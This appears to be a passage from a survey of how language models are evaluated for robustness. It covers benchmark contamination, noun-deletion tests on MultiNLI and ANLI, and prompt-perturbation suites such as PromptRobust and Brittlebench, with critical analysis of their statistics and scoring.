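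In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 50 chat messages labelled for sentiment and 50 yes/no questions that require some reasoning, and edited them to test skills such as handling negation, synonyms and typos. They report various linguistic errors in both models.

Fifty items are too few to rank models this strong. If one model passes 90% of them and another passes 80%, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. Some of the edits are also doubtful. The negation example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon", and a model passes this type of test only if its answer reverses. But "not uncommon" means roughly the same as "common", so a model that reads the question correctly would answer "no" both times and fail. The typo example changes "I'm so tired"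 to "I'm so tried", which is harder than an ordinary misspelling because "tried" is a real word.

Strong models could also write new tests, so that experts would not have to edit every item. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) tried this with several language models and compared the results with contrast sets written by experts. Classifiers often scored higher on the sets from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test items, which suggests that these sets were too easy to be useful. The researchers who built the 2020 contrast sets expected automation to be difficult because it would usually require a model that could already do the task. GPT-4o can judge the sentiment of a film review, but when it rewrites one to reverse the sentiment, it may make the new opinion more obvious than the old one.

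## Whether leaked test items explain high scores

A model may get some of the suites' items right because it saw them in training. How much that matters depends on what leaked. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish leaked guidelines, leaked source text and leaked labels. Guidelines are the instructions that annotators followed, often with examples. Source text is the text an item is built from, such as the Wikipedia passage behind an ANLI premise. Labels are the correct answers, and leaking them undermines a test the most.

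If test labels leak, the score is worthless. Leaked labels from the training split are a milder problem. The score can still be compared with the scores of other models trained on that split, but it no longer shows what a model can do without practice on the task.

Test items can leak in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched very large collections of web text for benchmark items and found copies in papers and blog posts that quoted an item as an example, and in other quizzes built from the same benchmark. Users can also leak items by typing them into chat models. Sainz and colleagues point out that companies have a strong incentive to retrain their chat models on what users type, and researchers were already giving ChatGPT the public AdvGLUE items in February 2023.

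### Open exposure through instruction tuning

Some exposure is deliberate, since developers often include the training splits of older datasets in the task collections they use for instruction tuning. Google trained Flan-T5 on one such collection, which included training data for nearly all the tasks in its contrast-set tests. On those tasks, Flan-T5 is closer to a fine-tuned classifier than to a model with no training on the task, and it may have learned the same shortcuts as those classifiers. That could be why its accuracy on BoolQ and DROP rose without a matching rise in consistency.

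A model can gain more than 40 points on PAWS-QQP by training on the dataset's training split, without seeing any leaked test items. Models trained only on QQP did no better than chance on PAWS-QQP. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that RoBERTa scored 94.2% after fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP's own training set of roughly 12,000 pairs. An instruction-tuned model's score on PAWS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether its developers included PAWS in the tuning data.

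### Counting overlaps

The usual way to look for leaks is to search the training data for runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens (n-grams) from a test item. GPT-3's developers used runs of 8 to 13 and flagged an item if any run matched. Other developers flag an item if the share of its tokens in matching runs passes a threshold. Short runs produce false alarms because they match common phrases, while long runs miss copies with small changes.

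Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed choosing between such methods by their effect on scores. Their measure, estimated performance gain, is a model's accuracy on the full test minus its accuracy on the clean subset, meaning the items that the search did not flag. If the search flags a share $q$ of the items, and the model's accuracy is $a_f$ on those and $a_c$ on the clean ones, then

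$$\mathrm{EPG}=\bigl[q\,a_f+(1-q)\,a_c\bigr]-a_c=q\,(a_f-a_c).$$

Suppose a search flags 40% of a test, and a model gets 90% of the flagged items and 80% of the clean ones right. Its accuracy on the full test is 84%, four points higher than on the clean items, so the estimated gain from contamination is four points.

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring overlap between test items and training data, using 13 benchmarks and seven models. Counting only matches longer than eight tokens missed leaks that had raised scores, and even one copy of a test item in the training data could affect results. Larger models generally gained more from leaks than smaller ones. None of the benchmarks was an NLI dataset or a robustness suite.

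A positive gain on this measure doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, because the flagged items may be easier for reasons unrelated to the leak. A high rate of overlap also need not produce any gain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimates 52% contamination for the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions, with virtually no effect on performance.

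### Why nearly every ANLI item looks leaked

Zha and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model called ALIGN on 28 datasets, including the training splits of ANLI and PAWS. They checked up to 1,000 items from each test against this training data and flagged any item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with it. They reported no results for subsets of fewer than 100 items.

| Test set | Flagged, % | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, flagged | Estimated gain |
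|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round | 99.1 | 75.8 | – | 75.9 | – |
| ANLI, second round | 99.4 | 52.4 | – | 52.3 | – |
| ANLI, third round | 99.9 | 52.3 | – | 51.7 | – |
| PAWS | 16.5 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| PAWS-QQP | 78.4 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 92.8 | −3.5 |

Most of the matches that Zha and colleagues checked by hand came from the premises, so the first three rows don't show that ANLI is useless. Many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages, and ALIGN's training data included other datasets built from Wikipedia. Such a match exposes the source text but not the hypothesis or the label. Because these matches leave almost no clean items, nobody can calculate the gain from leakage.

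The gain of 0.9 points on PAWS is within the sampling error. On PAWS-QQP the gain is negative, because the model did worse on the flagged items. The clean subset has at most 216 items, but the difference is still probably too large to be due to chance. PAWS puts very similar sentences into pairs with opposite labels, so a familiar sentence may sometimes suggest the wrong answer.

Madaan and colleagues had the same problem with ANLI. They measured overlap with 8-grams, and almost every ANLI item contained at least one match. When they counted every such item as contaminated, the estimated gain rose sharply, but it changed erratically as they relaxed the threshold. They attributed this to the tiny number of clean items. On SNLI, MultiNLI and alphaNLI, the search flagged large parts of the data at low thresholds, but the overlap had no effect on accuracy.

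Their conclusion that leaks did not raise NLI scores is based only on the two models they trained from scratch, because calculating the gain requires the training data. It does not cover the released Llama and Mistral models whose scores they reported. The smaller of the two models they trained still scored at chance level on most of the datasets, so its results are weak evidence of how much a stronger model could gain from the same leaks.

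Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, cite both analyses and conclude that ANLI's labels have not leaked. The analyses don't establish this, because neither searched for labels. They make a stronger point when they add that low scores on ANLI don't rule out contamination, because a model may have been trained on an item and still get it wrong.

### What researchers have measured on the other suites

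The broadest record of known leaks comes from a 2024 workshop that asked researchers to submit evidence to a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 entries from 23 contributors. It lists PAWS among the datasets whose development or test items were found in four large training corpora: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama-V2. It also lists ANLI as contaminated for three model families, GPT-3, FLAN and GLaM. An entry requires only that the reported contamination was above 0%, so it doesn't show that many items leaked or that their labels leaked too.

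The entries for PAWS probably come from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which checked 82 datasets against four corpora. It counted an item as contaminated only if all its input texts appeared in the same document. For a dataset like PAWS, this is a better test than counting n-grams, because one sentence of a pair is often an artificial rearrangement of the other and is unlikely to appear in the same document as the original by accident. The method still ignores labels and misses copies with minor changes.

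The workshop's tables of contaminated datasets do not list AdvGLUE, HANS or CheckList. This is little evidence that they did not leak, because the tables omit unchecked datasets as well as clean ones. Madaan and colleagues searched for HANS and found almost no overlap, but their search could miss copies because HANS sentences are short. "The doctor near the actor danced" has six words, so an 8-gram containing it must include part of the hypothesis, and a copy with different formatting between the two sentences would not match. There seems to be no published measurement for AdvGLUE or CheckList.

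AdvGLUE's hidden test set should protect its labels, although private test sets made no visible difference in the study of 60 benchmarks. The original GLUE items behind it are more exposed. The workshop report lists GLUE for all four corpora and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An older study of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), distinguished inputs that leaked alone from inputs that leaked with their labels, and found no GLUE-style labels that had leaked through datasets hosted on the web.

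Leaked original items can raise scores on one suite and lower them on another. A model that has memorised a film review as positive will still label it correctly after a typo is added, so its AdvGLUE score goes up. In a contrast set, a small edit reverses the correct answer, so a model that repeats the memorised label gets the edited review wrong and its consistency score goes down. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised many of AdvGLUE's original labels, since it missed about 12% of the unaltered items in DecodingTrust.

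A model that has memorised a test item's exact wording might recognise the clean item but not the altered one, and the resulting drop would look like a lack of robustness. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this effect to test for contamination on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, on the reasoning that if familiar wording has inflated the score, accuracy should fall as the wording moves away from the original. A drop in accuracy when items are altered without changing their correct labels can therefore mean either that the model is fragile or that its clean score was too high.

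### Taking the nouns out

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used much harsher edits to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts. Earlier work had shown that classifiers fine-tuned on MultiNLI keep much of their accuracy when all the nouns are deleted, although people find many of the edited items difficult or impossible to label. A language model that does the same may have memorised the items in training, or it may be using surface cues that remain after the deletion.

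Here is an invented contradiction, with two of the study's edits.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The museum opens its doors to visitors on Sunday. | The museum never lets visitors in on Sunday. |
| Nouns removed | The opens its to on. | The never lets in on. |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | museum opens doors visitors Sunday | museum lets visitors Sunday |

Deleting the nouns makes it impossible to tell what the sentences are about, but it leaves the word "never", which often signals a contradiction in MultiNLI. Keeping only the nouns and verbs removes that cue while leaving the topic clear. The study used 19 edits, including deleting other word classes, shuffling words and removing the premise.

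Models start from different scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare the share of above-chance accuracy that each one retains:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, one third for three labels. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 90.8% on MultiNLI and 73.3% without nouns, so it retained 40.0 of 57.5 points, or 70%. On the first round of ANLI it fell from 74.0% to 42.5% and retained only 23%. These figures use centred scores, and the centring matters a lot here. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the noun-free MultiNLI items, and its retained share is 22% from raw accuracy but 49% after centring.

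The next table gives $R$ in percent. The last four columns are for new items created for the study. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New, MultiNLI style, no nouns | New, cue-free, no nouns | New, MultiNLI style, nouns and verbs only | New, cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
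| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Every system that answers directly retained 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The larger OLMo was clearly better than the smaller one on intact ANLI items, but the two retained similar shares on both datasets. RoBERTa, which learned the task from MultiNLI's training items, showed the same gap between datasets as the language models. This suggests that the gap comes from the datasets.

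### Three searches for memorised items

MultiNLI is older and more widely copied than ANLI, so memorisation could also produce this gap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

They first hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. For pairs of texts, Qwen found the exact word 43–70% of the time, but it could often copy the word from the other text, so this was not strong evidence of memorisation. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about the same for ANLI and MultiNLI.

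The second indicator, Min-K%++, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the least likely tokens of an item. If even these probabilities are high, the model may have trained on the text. The first two rounds of ANLI stood out for OLMo 3 32B but not for Qwen.

The third check searched for 13-grams directly in the public training data of OLMo 2, because OLMo 3 had no searchable index yet. It found 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 71% in the second, but only 21% of those in MultiNLI. People wrote the hypotheses specially for the datasets, and the search found only 1–4% of the long ones in both. OLMo was therefore trained on much of ANLI's source text but few complete items, which also explains the high Min-K%++ scores.

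If exposure helped, damaging the text should lower scores less on items with a familiar premise. Only seven of 80 comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar premises showed a reliable difference, with some favoring familiar premises and others unfamiliar ones. Chance alone would produce about four. However, half of the comparisons involve Qwen and Muse Glimmer, and OLMo's data are only a rough guide to what those two models trained on. A leaked hypothesis would be better evidence of a leaked item, but too few hypotheses turned up to repeat the test with them.

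Shortcuts were a better explanation than leaked items, at least for some models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MultiNLI into easy and hard items using a classifier given only the hypothesis, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. For OLMo 3 32B, removing the nouns lowered the score by 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, while keeping only nouns and verbs lowered it more on the easy items. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. The other five models did not show it consistently, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were removed.

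### 368 new items

The 148 new items in the earlier table of scores come from a set of 368 that none of the models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis discarded any source sentence that shared a 13-gram with OLMo's training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. The 148 items are cue-free, meaning they avoid well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Another 168 follow MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the last 52 are pairs from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

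If models were robust on MultiNLI because they had memorised it, the effect should disappear on new items, but it persisted. With nouns removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed for all seven models that took this test. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the reversal because both sets were new, but the reversal would be expected if words like "not" and "never" carried the cues.

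The individual differences are less certain than this agreement makes them seem. DeepSeek's advantage on MultiNLI-style items without nouns is only four points, well within the error for sets of this size. All the models also answered the same items, so the eight similar results are not independent confirmations. The gaps on items with only nouns and verbs are larger, at 12 to 26 points.

The new items probably exaggerate the problem in MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of the new MultiNLI-style items right, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI, so the new items have stronger cues than the originals. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items had a label from only one volunteer.

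### When damaged items are too easy

Removing every noun, unlike adding a typo, often makes the answer impossible to work out. If a model still gives the original label much of the time, the label must be predictable from something other than the meaning of the two sentences. High accuracy on such items therefore shows a fault in the dataset, and a higher $R$ is not a reason to prefer one model to another.

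A model may still understand the intact sentences. All eight models did well on the undamaged cue-free items, so they can evidently draw inferences without the known cues. MultiNLI can't show whether a model is using the cues or inference, because both lead to the same answer.

Background knowledge can also keep accuracy high. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. When the researchers removed the passages, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions. The researchers used a ranking score because the models tended to answer "yes" when evidence was missing. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on biomedical knowledge rather than wording cues.

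Grok is the exception in the main comparison, retaining 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may let it recover missing words from the context, or make it less dependent on cues. But Grok is only one model, tested on fewer items, and its answers could not be centred. A rough 95% interval for the gap between its two retained shares runs from about −10 to 20 points, which is well below OLMo's gap of about 50 points but includes Mistral's gap of 13. Grok also retained more on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items without cues, so reasoning does not seem to stop a model from using cues.

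The study explains why models still score well on damaged MultiNLI text better than it explains their scores on intact text. A model could have memorised an item, which would raise its score on the intact version, and still fail to recognise that item without its nouns. All eight models scored at least 98% on the new, intact MultiNLI-style items, higher than on MultiNLI itself, so they don't need leaked answers to do this kind of inference. This is only limited evidence that leaks don't explain their MultiNLI scores, because the new items are easier and the researchers had removed those with disputed labels.

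For the closed models, nobody outside the companies can check what was in the training data, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that these models may have memorised parts of MultiNLI. Exact n-gram searches would also miss copies that had been paraphrased, or reformatted in a code repository. NLI is by far the best-studied case, and its cues come from the habits of crowd workers writing hypotheses. CheckList's templates and AdvGLUE's edited film reviews have a different origin, so the MultiNLI result cannot replace a test of those suites.

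## PromptRobust and Brittlebench: altering the whole prompt

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the text it has to label, while a prompted model also receives an instruction, often a few worked examples, and a description of the form its answer should take. A tester can alter any of these as well as the text itself. An edit to the instruction affects every item that uses it, whereas an edit to a film review affects only one item. Editing the instruction may also change how the model words its answer, which can cause the scoring program to mark a right answer as wrong. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over how often this happens.

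### Attacking the instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), first released as PromptBench, applies attacks from the BERT years to instructions. It leaves the test items unchanged and searches for a version of the instruction that lowers a model's score on a whole sample of items. The examples below edit an instruction that tells the model to "calculate the answer to the following problem".

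| Level | What the attack does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger and DeepWordBug introduce typos | "calculate the answex" |
| Word | TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replace words | "calculate the address" |
| Sentence | Two attacks add irrelevant text at the end | "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | GPT-4 writes the instruction in another language and Google's translator turns it back into English | "Compute the result of" |

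The suite covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, eight of them from GLUE and the rest on general knowledge, reading, translation and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues started with nine models but dropped three that could barely do the tasks with a clean instruction. For the other six they report a performance drop rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}.$$

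A fall from 80% to 60% counts as a relative drop of 25%. Word-level attacks caused the largest drops, averaging 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-ATTACK. Typos caused drops of around 20%, and irrelevant sentences 11–12%. By model, the drop was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

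GPT-4's low figure is hard to compare with the others because Zhu and colleagues did not attack it directly, which would have cost too much. They instead gave it instructions that had made ChatGPT answer wrongly. Such instructions generally transferred poorly between models, much as AdvGLUE's items had a weaker effect on models they were not made for.

Vicuna's figure is doubtful for a different reason. With a clean instruction it scored 21% on SST-2, far below chance, so most of its replies must have been unusable before any attack. A drop rate calculated relative to such a low score is also very unstable. When Vicuna was given instructions that BERT-ATTACK had made for Flan-T5, its average drop rate was −139%, meaning its scores more than doubled.

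GPT-4 had the same problem in a test that combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE's altered items. It got 94 of the 148 SST-2 reviews right with a clean instruction, three with an instruction altered by TextFooler, and none with one altered by BERT-ATTACK. The altered instructions probably stopped GPT-4 from answering with the expected labels.

Some of these instructions would confuse a person too, such as one to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful". Five volunteers judged at least 85% of a sample of altered instructions acceptable, and leaving out the unacceptable ones lowered the word-level rates only to 29% and 31%. But the volunteers were lenient enough to accept an instruction to "resolve the following mathematical answer".

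### Fifteen edits for eight benchmarks

Brittlebench, which a team led from Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October, does not search for damaging edits. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply the same 15 edits to every model and benchmark, in four groups:

- **Word-level edits** are typos, missing stopwords (such as "of" and "to"), spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
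- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Prompt augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the grammar or whatever it likes.

Some of the default settings are severe enough to produce text that few people would type. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and the edit that adds extra spaces inserts up to ten after about one in ten characters.

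Six of the eight base benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and GSM8K, which asks school mathematics problems. The main comparison includes two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

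An edit counts as meaning-preserving if the official answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked this for 2,400 items with the four riskiest edits (typos, missing stopwords, merged words and split words). It found five damaged items, so the paper reports that 99.8% kept their meaning. A split inside "greater than" is one example of such damage.

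Three experts also judged 35 items for each combination of benchmark and edit, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94%. If GPT-5 flagged as few of these items as it did in the larger sample, the experts must have marked about 6% as damaged. That is much more than 0.2% and could explain a small part of the drops from these edits. Human raters gave the paraphrases a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale about 98% of the time.

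### Splitting the variance

An average score cannot show whether a model misses the same items every time or different items each time. Romanou and colleagues therefore record whether the model is right ($Y=1$) or wrong ($Y=0$) on every version of every item, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

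$D$ stands for the item and $P$ for the version of the prompt. The first part is large when the model does much better on some items than on others. The second part is large when the model gets the same item right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model is right on all four versions of item A and on two of the four versions of item B.

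1. It is right in 6 of 8 cases, so the total variance is $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$.
2. Its accuracy is 1 on item A and 0.5 on item B. Each is 0.25 away from the mean of 0.75, so the variance from item difficulty is $0.25^2=0.0625$.
3. The variance within item A is 0 and within item B is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The average, 0.125, is the variance from the prompt.
4. Brittleness is $0.125/0.1875$, or two thirds.

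Brittleness was around half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. However, this ratio can be high even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. A model that gets 98 of 100 items right in every version and the other two right half the time has an accuracy of 99% and a brittleness of 51%. A second model is always right on 50 items, always wrong on 40 and right half the time on ten. It has five times as many unstable items, but its brittleness is only 10% because its consistent errors raise the total variance. The absolute variance from the prompt, 0.005 for the first model and 0.025 for the second, better measures how often edits change the result.

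Random guessing also raises the brittleness score. If a model guesses afresh on each version of a four-option question, no question is consistently harder for it than another, so its brittleness is close to 100%, whereas a model that always answers "A" has a brittleness of zero. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance comes from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues read this as a sign of saturation, meaning that the models have become similarly competent and now differ mainly in robustness. That may be true of MMLU, but GPQA is very hard for the smaller models, so unstable guessing is at least as good an explanation there.

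### Drops of up to 21 points

The table gives the clean score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and, for each group of edits, the drop in points caused by the most damaging one. A zero means no edit in the group noticeably lowered the score.

| Model | Clean, % | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
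| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits reduce every model's performance by a similar amount, regardless of its size. Romanou and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not solve the problem and that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones.

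These drops are large partly because only the worst edit is reported. Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from runs of spaces and GPT-5's 9.32-point drop from typos. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the drops are 3.2 and 5.5 points. Picking the worst of several noisy scores also exaggerates the effect. If six edits had no effect and their scores varied around the clean score with a standard deviation of one point, the worst would still be about 1.3 points below it on average. That is too small to account for the word-level drops, but it is larger than several figures in the last two columns.

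The difference between Claude and GPT-5 is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

GPT-5's score fell by 3.5 to 5.7 points under ten of the 15 edits, however mild they were. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, compared with only 0.2 for Claude, while padding barely changed it. This odd pattern may mean that something other than the edits differed between the runs, and a second clean run would have helped to check this. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with more. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average drop under three word-level edits shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

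### Missing answers in Brittlebench

Surprisingly, Qwen3 4B, a very small model, beats GPT-5 on the clean scores in the table, and Qwen3 32B beats Claude. These scores probably don't reflect the models' true abilities. Each model had to put its answer letter between a pair of tags so that a filter could extract it. A model that reasoned correctly but left out the tags would get no credit.

The separate analysis of Claude's reasoning gives some idea of the effect of missing answers, because it leaves out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. In that analysis, Claude without written reasoning scored 92.0% on clean questions and 89.2% on edited ones, a drop of 2.8 points. In the main results, the same three edits lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. Missing answers probably explain some of the difference, though the two analyses are not fully comparable, since one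 pools all the questions and the other averages the six benchmarks.

Formatting failures are an even better explanation for the largest drop. Quotation marks around the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, and this is the "21%" in the paper's abstract. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit left the model at 10.7%, far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Five quotation marks are unlikely to make a model systematically avoid the right answer, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form.

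On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the damaged words into its programs, which then would not run. The logic was often still correct. This is a real failure, but a different one from misunderstanding the request.

### When scoring creates the sensitivity

Two years after PromptRobust, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 instruction templates on six benchmarks. The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. Hua and colleagues compared this with having Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's written answer and decide whether it matched the correct one.

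The difference was large for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Under the usual method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second method, the standard deviation was half a point. The next table shows the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order. Each row uses the same models for both methods. For the last column, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

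| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Same result on all 12 templates, % of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88 |

MATH's usual scoring program already recognises equivalent formulas, and the rankings on MATH were stable without a judge. This supports the argument, and it means the problem is bad scoring rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

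The last column gives less support to Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness. People graded these answers, so a crude grading program can't explain why Gemma 2 got 48% of the GPQA questions right with some templates and wrong with others. The GPQA rankings of the four open models also remained unstable when the judge scored them. The published correlation for all seven models is higher, at 0.90, mainly because it includes three much stronger models, which are easy to rank above the other four.

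### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change, if it gains about as many right answers as it loses. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both average scores and individual answers for 13 models. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and ran the models without random sampling.

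Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. Qwen3 4B got 90.8% of the original GSM8K questions right, and 90.7% by majority vote over all versions of each question. But the two results differed on 5.7% of the questions, so the majority vote must have been wrong on about 2.9% that the model originally got right, and right on about 2.8% that it originally got wrong. On 23% of the questions, the model was right on some versions and wrong on others.

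On the two factual benchmarks, disagreement rates overstate how often correctness changes. Answers can be correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch between the last two also counts as a disagreement. Qwen3 1.7B changed category on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, although it got only about 1% of them right. Most of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faulty paraphrases may also explain part of the fall in average accuracy. On GSM8K, all 13 models, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Human readers agreed that 92–98% of the paraphrases, depending on the benchmark, meant the same as the original. If a few per cent were faulty, every model would lose a similar amount, which matches the GSM8K results. Majority voting, which can correct for one bad paraphrase, recovered most of the loss for nearly every model.

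Faghih and colleagues' clean scores raise further doubts about Brittlebench's. Qwen3 32B scored 94.2% on GSM8K in their study but 65.1% in Brittlebench. The settings differed, but a 29-point gap on unaltered school mathematics problems is too large to reflect much about the model's mathematical ability.

### How much a changed ranking means

In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This calculation did not include Claude or GPT-5. An earlier study, *State of What Art?* (2024), also found that paraphrased instructions can produce very different rankings. It used 100 items per instruction, and its most striking examples are the pairs of instructions whose rankings agreed least.

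A ranking changes even if just two neighbouring models swap places, which lowers the rank correlation for six models from 1 to 0.94. If each of the five neighbouring pairs swapped independently 18% of the time, the order would change in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlations in Brittlebench were between 0.80 and 0.91 for most edits. Only padding with quotation marks (0.67) or line breaks (0.63) reshuffled the models much more, and missing answers are also most likely with padding.

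Models with similar scores can easily swap ranks by chance. Suppose an edit to the prompts changes whether each model is right on 10% of the items in a 500-item test, with gains and losses equally likely. The gap between two models would then shift with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A one-point lead would reverse about three times in ten, even if both models were equally robust.

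Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so they could not separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation, and they therefore call their prompt variance an upper bound. For a rough comparison, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, measured how often two answers to the same question match when only the prompt, the order of the options or the random seed changes. For Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, answers matched 70.8% of the time across prompts and 76% across option orders. The model's overall average of 74% implies about 75% across seeds. Changing the wording was therefore only slightly more disruptive than rerunning the same prompt. However, the seed test used a fairly random setting, while Brittlebench ran Claude with random sampling turned off, which should reduce this variation a lot.

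Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions with five paraphrases each. Most models did worse on the paraphrases, but the order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

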